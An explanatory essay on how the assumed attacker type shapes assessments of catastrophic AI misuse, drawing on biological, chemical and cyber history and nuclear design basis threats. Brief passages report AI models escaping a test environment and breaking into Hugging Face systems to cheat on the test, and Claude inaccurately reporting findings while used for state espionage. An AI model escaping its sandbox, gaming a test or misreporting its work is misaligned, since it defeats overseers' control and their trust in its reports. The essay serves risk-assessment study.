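# How the assumed attacker changes conclusions about catastrophic AI misuse

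## Types of attacker and the thresholds a scenario must reach

Catastrophic misuse of AI means the deliberate use of an AI model to help cause mass casualties or very large economic damage, for example through a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Several AI companies test their models for this danger before releasing them. These tests show what a model can do, but an attack also depends on the user's training, money, equipment and wish to do harm. People who judge a model's danger therefore have to assume what type of person or organisation would use it, and this assumed user is called the assumed attacker.

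Misuse scenarios need a threshold above which harm counts as catastrophic. *California SB 53* (2025), a law on large AI developers, sets it at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

A developer has a model that can explain laboratory work to a beginner and suggest why an experiment failed, and wants to know whether someone could use it to start an outbreak that kills more than 50 people. The developer might first assume that the attacker is one person with a bachelor's degree in science, $50,000 in savings and a garage. Without the model, this person would almost certainly fail, because the work requires hands-on skills that people mostly acquire over years in a laboratory. The model supplies some of what this person lacks, so the developer might conclude that an outbreak remains improbable but that the model makes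 it noticeably more likely.

If the attacker is instead a government programme with dozens of specialists and purpose-built facilities, rather than the one in the garage, it could probably cross the casualty threshold without the model, which would save its staff some time. The developer would then reach a different verdict on the same model, reporting that the outcome is quite feasible and that the model has little to do with it.

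*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), uses the image of a gate and a ladder. The gate is the point at which a particular harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular attacker, and the ladder is the expertise and resources the attacker uses to reach it. Every attacker starts with some rungs, and AI can add some of the missing ones. The gate's height represents how difficult the outcome is to achieve, not how bad it would be.

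### Four types of attacker

A novice is one person, or a handful of people, whose specialist training, if any, goes no further than an undergraduate degree. The term "skilled individual" covers one to five people who have specialist training, such as a relevant doctorate, but no organisation behind them. An organised group is a terrorist or criminal organisation, not run by a state, with several specialists, money and facilities. A state programme is run or backed by a government and has large budgets, teams and facilities.

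*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a study for the research organisation GovAI, gives detailed figures for biology. Its five tiers fit into the four types as follows.

| Type | Righetti's tier | People and training | Facilities | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Non-expert individual(s) | 1–5 people, none with more than an undergraduate degree | Basic home setup | $10K–$1M |
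| Skilled individual | Highly skilled individual(s) | 1–5 people with relevant PhDs | Possible access to a university facility | $10K–$1M |
| Organised group | Somewhat capable group | Up to tens of relevant PhDs | Moderately sophisticated | $1M–$100M |
| State programme | Moderately capable group | More than tens of relevant PhDs | Purpose-built | $10M–$1B |
| State programme | Highly capable group | World-class team from industry and academia | State-of-the-art | More than $100M, up to $10B |

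Righetti's tiers do not match the attacker types used here exactly. He describes state affiliation as plausible for his "moderately capable" tier and likely for the top one, so a very rich private organisation could belong to either. Budgets also overlap. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect behind the 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway, spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction by the estimate he cites, while South Africa spent about $30 million on its state bioweapons programme. He marks only the Aum figure as adjusted for inflation, so the comparison is rough. Al-Qaeda spent about $900,000 on the September 11 plot, which is within the budget range for a novice. Unlike a novice, it had an organisation with an income of about $30 million a year, which could recruit people and keep a plot going.

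State programmes also differ enormously in scale. The same set of estimates ranges from $30 million for South Africa to $35 billion for the Soviet Union, with Iraq at $80 million and the United States at $700 million. An assessor who describes the attacker only as a "state" therefore leaves open a wide range of possible budgets.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline for AI developers, lists nearly the same four categories: state actors, organised violent groups, individuals with advanced scientific expertise, and lone actors or small groups with limited expertise and resources. The institute drew these up for chemical and biological misuse. They also apply to cyberattacks, though doctorates and laboratories matter much less there because an attacker can run the whole operation online.

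All four types of attacker are human. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models, during an internal cybersecurity test, had broken out of their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. According to CSIS, the models were looking for information to help them cheat on the test. An assessor who starts from an assumed attacker will miss cases like this, because no novice, group or state was behind the intrusion.

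### Capability and intent

The tiers describe attackers' capability but not their intent. In written testimony on homeland security, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, wrote that terrorism risk exists only where a person or group has both the capability and the intent to attack a vulnerable target, with consequences that people care about.

States are the clearest example of attackers with capability but little sign of intent. The Soviet Union built an enormous bioweapons programme, yet the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) judged states unlikely to mount large biological attacks in the near term because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise. Lone attackers, terrorists and apocalyptic groups have far less capability but, according to CNAS, a record of trying. Intent also varies in degree. Righetti counts someone as pursuing a biological weapon only once they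 have put in roughly a month of effort, which excludes people who merely talk about it.

Whether people attempt an attack depends partly on whether they expect to succeed, because people who think a task is hopeless tend not to start it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute lists perceived difficulty among the "motivational barriers" to an attack, and warns that a model's help could make complex work look manageable and reduce the need for collaborators. A model can therefore lead to new attempts as well as improve the ones that would have happened anyway. In Righetti's scenario with strong AI help, the share of people without a biology doctorate who try to make a weapon doubles, while the share among those with one stays the same.

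### Expected harm

Willis, Morral and colleagues (2005), in *Estimating Terrorism Risk*, urged the U.S. Department of Homeland Security to define terrorism risk consistently as expected annual consequences. That is the harm an average year would bring if one could average over very many years, with rare disasters counted in proportion to their rarity. Writers on the subject usually break risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Danger Zone*, a review of more than 60 articles and reports. In plainer terms:

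expected harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

Righetti's model splits the same product into more factors. The number of attempts is the number of people of a given type times the share who try. The chance of success is the share who could do the laboratory work, times the share who would get past practical obstacles such as the police, times the chance that an outbreak takes hold. The harm is the number of deaths in the resulting epidemic.

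The assumed attacker affects every term, starting with how many such people exist. Righetti estimates that about 150,000 people worldwide hold a doctorate in laboratory biology and could afford the equipment. His estimates are about 20 million for people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and about 200 million for everyone else. By these estimates, novices outnumber skilled individuals by more than a thousand to one, though any of the figures could be off by a factor of two or more. CNAS lists only four states whose possible bioweapons capabilities concern the U.S. State Department.

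An attacker must complete every step in an ordered sequence, called the attack chain, before any harm occurs. Moderate differences in skill at each step therefore become very large differences in the chance of completing the whole chain. For example, if a chain has five independent steps, a novice with a 50% chance at each would complete all five about 3% of the time, while a state programme with a 95% chance at each would do so about 77% of the time.

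The harm from a successful attack may depend on the attacker in some scenarios but not in others. Righetti discusses an attack with a biological weapon that does not spread from person to person, which the U.S. Office of Technology Assessment estimated in 1993 could kill between 130,000 and 3 million people. Such an attack might require industrial-scale production, so he considers it plausible only for groups with at least moderate resources. A disease that spreads by itself does not need production on that scale, so his model applies the same estimate of deaths to every type of individual, whatever their training.

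### What the model adds

The last factor that depends on the attacker is uplift, the increase in an attacker's chance of success, scale or speed that comes from using an AI model. Researchers measure it by comparing people who have the model with people who have only existing tools, such as a search engine.

Suppose the model raises the novice's chance at one step of the five-step chain from 50% to 90%. The novice's chance of completing the chain nearly doubles, from 3.1% to 5.6%. If the model also makes one of the state programme's steps certain, the state's chance grows by about a twentieth, from 77% to 81%. Yet the state gains four percentage points and the novice two and a half, so the model adds more to the state's chance of success per attempt. The novice's larger relative gain is therefore not enough to support the common claim that AI matters most for novices. That claim also requires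 that novices will make many more attempts, or that better models will remove more of the steps that stop them.

Righetti argues from the room left to improve. He quotes a 2024 assessment by Rose and colleagues, who put a novice's present chance of succeeding with a pandemic pathogen at 0–5%, a highly skilled individual's at 55–75% and a "somewhat capable" group's at 40–50%. Someone at 65% can gain at most 35 percentage points, and someone at 2% can gain 98. That makes novices the natural place to look for a large effect, though it doesn't establish that any model has one. (The lone expert also scores above the group, an odd result if one takes the four types as steps on a single scale of danger.)

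The pattern reverses with nuclear weapons. A model may explain uranium enrichment, but CSIS points out that it cannot supply centrifuges or fissile material, so a novice would have only the explanation. States that already have scientists, industry and civilian reactors could use the same help. Uplift is greatest for attackers who mainly lack something the model can provide. States may also get more out of a given model than a novice would, since the AI Safety Institute's list of relevant capabilities includes building tools around a model, retraining it on private data, stealing it and getting round its safeguards.

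### Whether an attacker could, and how likely it is that one does

Whether a given type of attacker could ever reach the threshold depends on capability, but the likelihood that one does also depends on how many try. The figures below are invented, and every success in them kills more than 50 people.

| Type | Attempts per year | Chance of success per attempt | Yearly chance that one succeeds | Deaths per success | Expected deaths per year |
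|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 10 | 0.1% | 1% | 100 | 1 |
| Skilled individual | 0.05 | 10% | 0.5% | 100 | 0.5 |
| Organised group | 0.01 | 30% | 0.3% | 1,000 | 3 |
| State programme | 0.0005 | 90% | 0.045% | 10,000 | 4.5 |

The state programme has the highest chance of success per attempt, and the novice has the lowest. The order is exactly reversed when attackers are ranked by the yearly chance that somebody of their type succeeds. An assessor who ignores attackers with less than a 5% chance per attempt would therefore leave out novices, who account for more than half of the yearly chance of a catastrophe in this example. Ranking by expected deaths gives a third order, because it also takes into account how many people each success would kill.

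If a model triples the novice's chance of success, from 0.1% to 0.3%, the novice still fails 997 times in 1,000, and most people would still answer "no" to the capability question. But the yearly chance that an attacker of any type succeeds rises from about 1.8% to 3.8%. If the model instead raises the state's chance from 90% to 95%, the yearly chance barely changes.

State programmes matter as well as novices. If a model enabled the state programme to kill 100,000 people per success instead of 10,000, expected deaths from that row would rise from 4.5 to 45 a year, far more than the other three rows combined, even if no attacker succeeded more often. Righetti distinguishes raising the maximum harm the most capable attackers can cause from spreading existing skills to more people. His estimates focus on the spread of skills, and he suggests reading them as a lower bound on total biological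 risk.

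## What past attacks show about each type of attacker

The harm done by past attackers, from novices to state programmes, does not rise steadily with their budget and training. Two men with a truck bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City, while Iraq's biological weapons programme, with about a hundred staff and a budget in the tens of millions of dollars, has no known victims. The amount of harm depends a lot on the weapon and, in cyberattacks, on the victim.

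The table sets some of the best-documented cases against the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion.

| Type | Case | Deaths | Serious injuries | Losses | Over 50 casualties? | Over $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Oklahoma City bombing, 1995 | 168 | 83 survivors in hospital | About $650 million | Yes | No |
| Skilled individual | Anthrax letters, 2001 | 5 | At most 17 | About $320 million in clean-up | No | Not on clean-up alone |
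| Organised group | Rajneeshee poisonings, 1984 | 0 | 45 people in hospital | No agreed figure | Only if milder illness counts | No |
| Organised group | Aum Shinrikyo's biological attempts, 1990–95 | None known | None known | None known | No | No |
| Organised group | Aum's attack on the Tokyo subway, 1995 | 12 or 13 | 54 | No agreed figure | Only if serious injuries count | Unclear |
| Organised group | September 11 attacks, 2001 | Nearly 3,000 | No agreed figure | $21.6 billion in property and clean-up in New York | Yes | Yes |
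| Organised group | Change Healthcare, 2024 | None confirmed | None confirmed | About $3.1 billion | No | Yes, if response costs and lost business count |
| Organised group (presumed) | Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | None known | None known | About £1.9 billion ($2.5 billion) | No | Yes, if lost business counts |
| State programme | Soviet biological accident, Sverdlovsk, 1979 | 66 (official) | Up to 30 | No agreed figure | Yes, but by accident | Unclear |
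| State programme | Iraqi biological programme | None known | None known | None known | No | No |
| State programme | Iraqi chemical attack on Halabja, 1988 | Thousands | Thousands | No agreed figure | Yes | Unclear |
| State programme | WannaCry, 2017 | None confirmed | None confirmed | Billions of dollars | No | Yes, if disruption counts |
| State programme | NotPetya, 2017 | None confirmed | None confirmed | About $10 billion | No | Yes, if disruption counts |

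### Counting injuries and losses

In March 1995 five members of Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on Tokyo subway trains. Byers (2014), in *Deliberate chemical attack*, gives 12 deaths, 54 people severely injured and 980 moderately affected. *The Tokyo subway sarin attack has long-term effects on survivors* reports that the Tokyo police counted 13 deaths and 6,226 people who filed an injury report. The deaths alone are far below the threshold of 50. Deaths and severe injuries together total 66 or 67, which exceeds it, and counting every injury report would bring the total to more than a hundred times the threshold.

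Aum had already killed 8 people and injured about 660 in a 1994 nerve gas attack in Matsumoto. The injury count includes both severe and slight injuries, so we can't tell from it whether the attack would qualify.

The Rajneeshee case is even closer to the threshold. In 1984 followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, who had built a commune in Oregon, contaminated food at restaurants in a nearby town, hoping to keep voters at home during a county election. Török and colleagues (1997), writing in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, counted 751 people ill, of whom 45 went to hospital. Nobody died. The attack falls six people short of the threshold if an injury must involve a hospital stay to count as serious, but easily meets it if several days of illness is enough.

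Losses raise the same difficulty. Bram, Orr and Rapaport (2002) put the cost of destroyed property and clean-up in New York City after September 11 at $21.6 billion, which exceeds the threshold on any reasonable definition of loss. The anthrax letters destroyed almost nothing, but Schmitt and Zacchia (2012) estimated that decontaminating post offices and government buildings cost about $320 million. The loss from the letters is therefore near zero if only physical damage counts, and about a third of the threshold if clean-up is included. Adding lost business and new mail-screening equipment would raise the total further. Nearly all of the loss from cyberattacks is indirect in this way.

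### Money and staff against results in biological programmes

The Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Smithson, in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, counts 40 to 50 facilities and about 65,000 scientists, engineers and technicians, and describes a five-year plan, approved in 1987, worth a billion dollars. There is no confirmed case of the Soviet Union using its biological weapons against an enemy.

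The programme's worst known harm was to Soviet citizens, when a military plant in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax over part of the city in 1979. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* gives the Soviet figures of 96 cases and 66 deaths, alongside witnesses' estimate of about 105 deaths and a published claim of as many as a thousand. The true number is unknown, partly because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Even the official count passes the casualty threshold. The accident mainly shows that a state could make material able to kill on this scale. It is weak evidence of how well the state could have delivered the material, and no evidence of whether it wanted to.

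Japan's programme did kill people deliberately. *A Historical Review of Military Medical Strategies for Fighting Infectious Diseases* attributes thousands of Chinese deaths to human experiments by Unit 731, the Japanese army's biological warfare unit in Manchuria. The deaths occurred over years, and many victims were prisoners the unit already held. Experimenting on captives does not require a government to solve any of the problems of reaching a distant and unwilling population.

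Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, argued that the main obstacles to making bioweapons are intangible and have to do with knowledge and how people organise their work. Her 2014 book of the same title compared the large sums states spent with the little they got. The United States had a small arsenal after 27 years of work. In twelve years, South Africa's programme produced only poisons for assassinations. Iraq's programme lasted twenty years, yet its bombs would have destroyed most of the biological agent they carried.

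She is also critical of the Soviet programme, arguing that its most ambitious work never got beyond exploration. Smithson, who has interviewed over a hundred former Soviet weapons scientists, thinks it had much more technical success. Their disagreement matters for estimating the most that a state could do, because the Soviet programme was the best funded. There is less doubt about the weaker results in Iraq and South Africa.

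Ouagrham-Gormley's explanation relies on tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire by practice and can't fully write down. A scientist may know from the look of a culture that something is wrong without being able to say how. Such skills usually pass between people who work side by side for months. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she gives an example from laser research. During the Cold War, Western physicists suspected their Soviet colleagues of inventing measurements that nobody in the West could match. After the Soviet Union broke up, a Soviet scientist visited a British laboratory and showed how he made them. The British still needed about a year of practice to get the same results, and she thinks they persisted because they had seen that it was possible.

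Civilian expertise doesn't transfer directly to weapons work either. When the Soviet Union founded one of its main weapons institutes in the 1970s, it recruited leading virologists from a nearby university. They took about five years to learn weapons work, even with training from experienced staff at another Soviet institute. Veterans of the American program said they had needed about two decades because they started with no one to learn from. The Soviet virologists would rank near the top of any scale of individual skill, and they had a state's support.

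She recommends judging attackers by what they know at the start. People with no background in biology may find it impossible to learn enough. Career biologists would have less to learn but would still need years, and former weapons scientists could probably recover their old skills sooner. An attacker's starting knowledge is more informative than their budget. It also doesn't depend on which of the four types they belong to, since an organised group may contain no one with relevant experience and a lone individual may be a retired weapons scientist.

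Secrecy makes all this worse, because staff learn by talking to each other, and a covert programme has to keep them from doing so. Smithson describes new Soviet recruits who found it odd that they were not allowed to speak to scientists in neighbouring laboratories. Most never learned the full scope of the work even in their own institute. The Soviet state could make up for some of this by hiring more people, which a small group hiding from the police cannot do. Ouagrham-Gormley found the same constraints in Aum Shinrikyo and in South Africa's programme as in the larger programmes.

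### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

No other terrorist group has come as close as Aum to having the resources of a small state programme. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, some two dozen properties there and offices in three other countries, according to Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. The head of its biological work had studied virology at doctoral level, and another senior member was a doctor. Ouagrham-Gormley's book puts its spending on biological weapons at about $10 million over six years. (Righetti's much higher figure covers all its weapons of mass destruction.)

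Most of what outsiders know about Aum's biological weapons work comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), a CNAS study whose researchers interviewed senior members, some of them on death row. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the study, reports that roughly a dozen people in the inner circle carried out the group's attacks in person, while ordinary members staffed the facilities, often without knowing what the facilities were for. Aum repeatedly tried to cause mass casualties with biological weapons, at targets including an airport and the Japanese parliament. The weapons are not known to have harmed anyone, including several members who accidentally exposed themselves.

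Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, concluded from Aum's failure that mass-casualty bioterrorism demands considerably more than many people had claimed. The group had money, staff and motivation. One objection is that a more sensible group might have succeeded. Bleek partly agrees. He thinks Aum's troubles owed as much to bungling as to the inherent difficulty of the task, and he warns that later groups may be less inept. But he also calls the failure overdetermined, because if Aum had overcome the obstacle that probably stopped it, it would have faced several others, any of which would probably have been enough to stop it.

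Aum succeeded with chemical weapons, which it turned to partly as a substitute for its failed biological work, and killed people with them in both Matsumoto and Tokyo. At the launch of the CNAS study, Danzig, a former U.S. Navy Secretary, said that biological work requires a hands-on feel, whereas suitably trained people can do chemical work largely from instructions. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) describes chemical weapons as the more accessible option for terrorists. An assessment that assumes "an organised group like Aum" therefore still needs to specify the weapon, because Aum harmed thousands of people with chemical weapons and nobody with biological ones.

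Aum's leader, Shoko Asahara, concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to lure groups like his into wasting their time.

The anthrax letters were the work of one person, who succeeded at a biological attack where Aum had failed. About 22 people fell ill, 11 of them with the inhaled form of the disease and the rest with a milder form. Five of those with the inhaled form died. *The Biosafety Research Road Map* attributes the letters to a civilian employee of a U.S. Army research institute. The U.S. Justice Department also concluded that an army scientist was responsible, but he died in 2008 before any trial, and a National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the material came from.

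If the attribution is right, the sender does not fit the skilled individual category well. He had no known accomplices, but he had spent his career in a government laboratory, with its training and equipment. The case is therefore good evidence of what an insider can do, but poor evidence about a biologist who has to work in a garage. The low death toll may also understate what the sender could have done, since he warned readers in the letters to take antibiotics, which suggests he was not trying to kill as many people as possible.

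### Conventional attacks by small groups

Timothy McVeigh and Terry Nichols met in the U.S. Army, and neither had a degree. In April 1995, McVeigh set off their bomb outside a federal building in Oklahoma City, killing 168 people. Mallonee and colleagues (1996), in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, counted 83 survivors admitted to hospital and 509 treated as outpatients. The usual estimate of the damage is about $650 million. The deaths alone were more than three times the casualty threshold, but the damage was below the dollar threshold.

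These two men would count as novices under any of the schemes that assessors use for biology. So novices have been able to cause more than 50 casualties since at least 1995, before anyone had a capable AI model. To find out what its own model adds, a company has to ask about a particular route to that harm.

Al-Qaeda's attacks of September 11, 2001, killed nearly 3,000 people on a budget no larger than some novices have. Nineteen men carried out the attacks, and several had learned to fly at ordinary flight schools. They didn't have to build a weapon, because they could hijack airliners full of fuel. The airliners supplied most of the destructive power, so the attackers needed only modest skill compared with the harm they did. Something similar is true of the costliest cyberattacks.

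### Cyberattacks by states and criminals

WannaCry, malicious software that locked the files on a computer and demanded payment, spread around the world within hours in May 2017. Tom Bossert, then White House homeland security adviser, blamed North Korea that December and wrote that the attack had cost billions. NotPetya followed in June 2017. It targeted Ukraine but spread to companies in many other countries. The White House blamed the Russian military and called the attack the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history. Bossert has put the damage at about $10 billion. In a 2020 indictment, the U.S. Justice Department said that just three of the victims, including a hospital group and a drug manufacturer, lost nearly $1 billion in total.

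Both attacks spread with the help of a hacking tool that unknown thieves had stolen from the U.S. National Security Agency and published. The tool gave North Korea and Russia an ability that had probably taken the United States years to develop, and any criminal who downloaded it could gain the same ability. A list of what each type of attacker can develop for itself would not have included that ability.

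Criminals have since caused losses of more than $1 billion as well. In February 2024 the ransomware gang ALPHV, also called BlackCat, shut down Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments for much of the American health system. Its owner, UnitedHealth, put the cost for that year at about $3.1 billion. UnitedHealth's chief executive told the U.S. Senate that the intruders had used stolen login details to enter a system that did not require a second proof of identity, and that the company had paid a $22 million ransom. UnitedHealth's loss was about 140 times the ransom. It was so large because thousands of hospitals and pharmacies depended on Change Healthcare, and the gang needed no special skill to exploit that dependence.

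Western officials often accuse Russia of sheltering such gangs, but there is no public evidence that the Russian state directed this attack.

Jaguar Land Rover, the British carmaker, stopped production for about five weeks after a cyberattack at the end of August 2025. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that grades the severity of cyberattacks, estimated that the attack cost the United Kingdom £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion) and affected more than 5,000 organisations. Most of the cost came from lost output at the carmaker and its suppliers. A loose collective of young hackers claimed responsibility, but the British authorities have not publicly confirmed the claim. If it is true, the attackers may have been closer to a handful of skilled novices than to an organisation with specialists and facilities.

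Criminals without known state backing have caused more than $1 billion in losses in a single incident at least once, and probably twice, if lost business and recovery costs count. If only damage to physical property counts, neither attack comes close to $1 billion, and it is doubtful whether WannaCry and NotPetya reached it. Legislators who write "property damage" into a threshold may not have intended this result.

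No cyberattack is known to have killed or seriously injured more than 50 people. The nearest candidates are attacks on hospitals, where delayed treatment causes harm that is hard to trace. WannaCry disrupted at least 80 hospital trusts in England, about a third of the total, but *A Retrospective Impact Analysis of the WannaCry Cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur et al., 2019) found no increase in deaths. After a ransomware attack on a London blood-testing company in 2024, one hospital trust confirmed that a delayed test result had contributed to a patient's death.

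Statistical work suggests that such cases add up. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) compared American hospitals under attack with similar hospitals at the same time, and estimated that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, from 2016 to 2021. That total is close to the casualty threshold, but it covers many attacks, so it would not count if the threshold applies to single incidents. It also leaves out everyone with other insurance. No one has identified the patients, because the method can only show that more people died than expected.

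### Recorded misuse of AI

Companies that sell AI models have begun publishing accounts of the misuse they detect. Nearly all the serious cases are cyberattacks, and none is known to have passed either threshold.

The best-known state case is a campaign that Anthropic described in *Disrupting the First Reported AI-Orchestrated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (November 2025). A group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, and believes the Chinese government sponsored, used Anthropic's Claude model against about thirty organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decisive points. Claude sometimes reported finding login details that did not work. The purpose was spying, so the absence of casualties is no surprise, and nobody has published a figure for the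 losses.

China's state programme already had people who could break into thirty organisations, so its main gain from using Claude was apparently that it needed fewer of them. Outside researchers fairly criticised Anthropic for not publishing the technical evidence that would let others check its account.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 describes attackers with fewer resources. One criminal used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and threatened to publish it. Some of the ransom demands exceeded $500,000. If all 17 had paid that sum, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than a hundredth of the dollar threshold, though the Change Healthcare attack shows that ransoms can be a poor measure of harm. Another user, apparently based in Britain, sold ransomware for $400 to $1,200 a copy. Anthropic judged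 that this user could not have built the more difficult parts without the model. The second case is closer to what people fear from novices, because the model supplied an ability the person seems to have lacked. Anthropic did not report how much damage the buyers did.

A February 2026 report from Amazon's security team supports the same conclusion. It describes a Russian-speaking criminal or small group with limited technical skill who used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewall devices in over 55 countries within about five weeks. The devices had weak passwords or other basic faults, and the attacker usually moved on to an easier target when it met better defences. AI let a fairly weak attacker reach many more victims but did not enable it to break into well-defended ones. This can still matter a great deal for expected harm, because the number of attempts rises and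 one of the weakly protected victims could be as critical as Change Healthcare.

Police have also found AI use in two physical attacks in the United States. The soldier who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT questions while planning the attack. He died and seven people had minor injuries. Federal investigators said the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs that May had used an AI chat program in his research. He was the only person to die. Neither investigation established that the attacker needed the AI, and the Oklahoma City bombing did far more harm without any.

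These accounts all come from attacks that somebody caught. A company sees only what happens on its own service, and a careful attacker could avoid being seen by running a freely downloadable model on private computers. State programmes are more able to do this than novices. Published cases may therefore include too many careless attackers and too few states, so counting them would be a poor way to judge how common each type of attacker is.

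The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models had no human attacker, so it belongs in none of these groups. It caused no reported injuries.

### What the cases leave out

Bleek counts only two known non-state efforts to make biological weapons and spread them through the air, Aum's and the anthrax letters. Neither caused more than 50 casualties. That sounds reassuring until one works out how little two failures can prove. If each effort had the same chance of success, *p*, and the two were independent, the chance of seeing no success would be (1 − *p*)². This drops below 5% only when *p* is above about 78%. By the usual standard of statistical evidence, then, the two cases rule out a chance of success higher than 78% and nothing else. Ten failures would bring the limit down to about 26%. (Aum attacked many times, but with the same people making the same mistakes, so its attempts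 can't count as separate trials.)

A long period without a given type of attack is only slight evidence that the risk is low. An attack with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a two in three chance of not happening at all in forty years. Danzig compared the danger from groups like Aum to Russian roulette, in which most chambers of the gun are empty. Several pulls of the trigger without a shot would be unsurprising even if the gun held a bullet.

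The list of known cases is also incomplete. The health officials who first investigated the Oregon outbreak did not recognise it as an attack, and the truth came out about a year later, only after the commune's leaders had split. In Tokyo, police took samples after neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of Aum's buildings, but nobody tested the samples until after the subway attack. Nobody noticed Aum's first biological attacks at the time, and they might never have become known if the group had dissolved in 1994.

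Missing cases can bias the record in either direction. Attempts that fail quietly or that their planners abandon go uncounted, which makes attackers look more successful than they are. The Norwegian terrorist Anders Breivik advocated biological weapons in his manifesto, but there is no evidence that he ever acquired the means to make them. No one knows how many others have considered the idea and dropped it. Other omissions bias the record the opposite way. A government can hide a disaster, as the Soviet Union did for years, and people may mistake a small deliberate outbreak for a natural one.

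Even a complete list of past attacks would not show whether they are rare because they are hard or because few people want to carry them out. In *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014) described the belief that terrorists want biological weapons for mass-casualty attacks as one of the field's "myths". If they are right, attacks are rare partly because of a lack of interest, and making the work easier would change less than one might think. But interest can depend on difficulty. Asahara concluded that biological weapons were a waste of effort, and someone who had watched a rival group succeed with them would conclude the opposite.

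How long a lack of skill will keep holding attackers back is the hardest thing to judge from past cases. Jefferson and colleagues argued in 2014 that new technology was not making biology easy for untrained people. One of their examples was a student in an annual competition where student teams engineer living cells. The student had hoped to learn laboratory work during the project, but gave it up after a few weeks because there was no time to master the basics, and left it to teammates trained in biology. Ouagrham-Gormley made the related point that machines automate parts of a task, but people still have to do the rest, including finding out what went wrong.

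Those arguments were about kits, published protocols and laboratory equipment, which can't answer questions. Righetti treats the lack of practical skill as a barrier that future AI systems might lower by coaching people through experiments and helping them correct failures. Written answers still can't replace a year of working beside someone in the laboratory if that person can't put the skill into words. But they could replace some of the advice that people now get from more experienced colleagues, and no attacker in the historical cases had such help on demand. Aum had money and time, and it kept going through years of failure, but it most obviously lacked someone who could tell it what it was doing wrong.

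## How governments choose an attacker in terrorism risk assessment

Governments had to choose assumed attackers long before anyone worried about AI models. They have to decide how many guards a nuclear power station needs and how much vaccine to store, and there have been too few biological attacks to base the vaccine decision on past cases. Three methods are common. A regulator can prescribe one attacker in writing, analysts can estimate the probability of many different attacks, or planners can work from a bad but plausible attack and say little about who carries it out.

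### Prescribing one attacker

A design basis threat is a written description of the attacker that a protected site must withstand. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*, the commission's regulations have included such threats since 1979, and operators of American nuclear power stations must defend against them "with high assurance".

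The commission's staff start with intelligence on what terrorists and criminals have done and what they seem able to do. The commissioners use this to choose the assumed attacker's attributes, which they write into a rule. Each operator then sets up its guards, barriers and alarms to stop an attacker with those attributes. A team of mock attackers tests these defenses at least once every three years.

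The attackers described in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope* are well trained, including in military skills, and willing to kill or be killed. They know which equipment to target. They carry automatic weapons and explosives, may arrive by land or water, and can attack as one group, as several groups through different entrances, or as separate individuals. Someone who works at the plant may give them information, disable alarms, or join the violence. Operators must also prepare for vehicle bombs, boat bombs, and cyberattacks, although the commission exempts some types of licensee from parts of the list.

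This attacker is closest to an organised group, but is heavily armed and has military rather than scientific skills. The public text doesn't specify a budget or the number of attackers. Operators need that number to work out how many guards they need, so the commission supplies such details in restricted documents.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967) does not require a company applying for a licence to protect its plant against an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person". The commission's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, adopted the rule after an opponent of a planned reactor in Florida raised the danger of an attack from Cuba. It reasoned that defending the country is the job of the armed forces and that no private company could be expected to do it. A federal appeals court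 upheld the rule in 1968.

The exclusion covers more than governments because it includes the words "or other person". When the commission revised the design basis threat in 2007, it described the result as a set of attacker features that private guards should reasonably have to defend against. The prescribed attacker therefore depends partly on what a regulator can fairly demand of a company.

*NRC updates terrorism regulations*, an article by World Nuclear News, reports that the revised design basis threat covered attacks from land, water and the internet but not from the air, even though the September 11 attackers had used airliners. The commission considered stopping hijacked aircraft the government's job. A plant could therefore meet its design basis threat in full and still be exposed to an attack by aircraft. In 2009 the commission separately required reactors to have procedures for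 responding to aircraft threats, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014).

The people who must pay for the defences may also influence the choice of attacker. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined an earlier revision. It found that after hearing from the nuclear industry, commission staff had dropped or changed some of the weapons they first proposed. GAO did not establish that cost was the reason, but it warned that the changes made it look as if staff had followed the industry's view of what was feasible to defend against.

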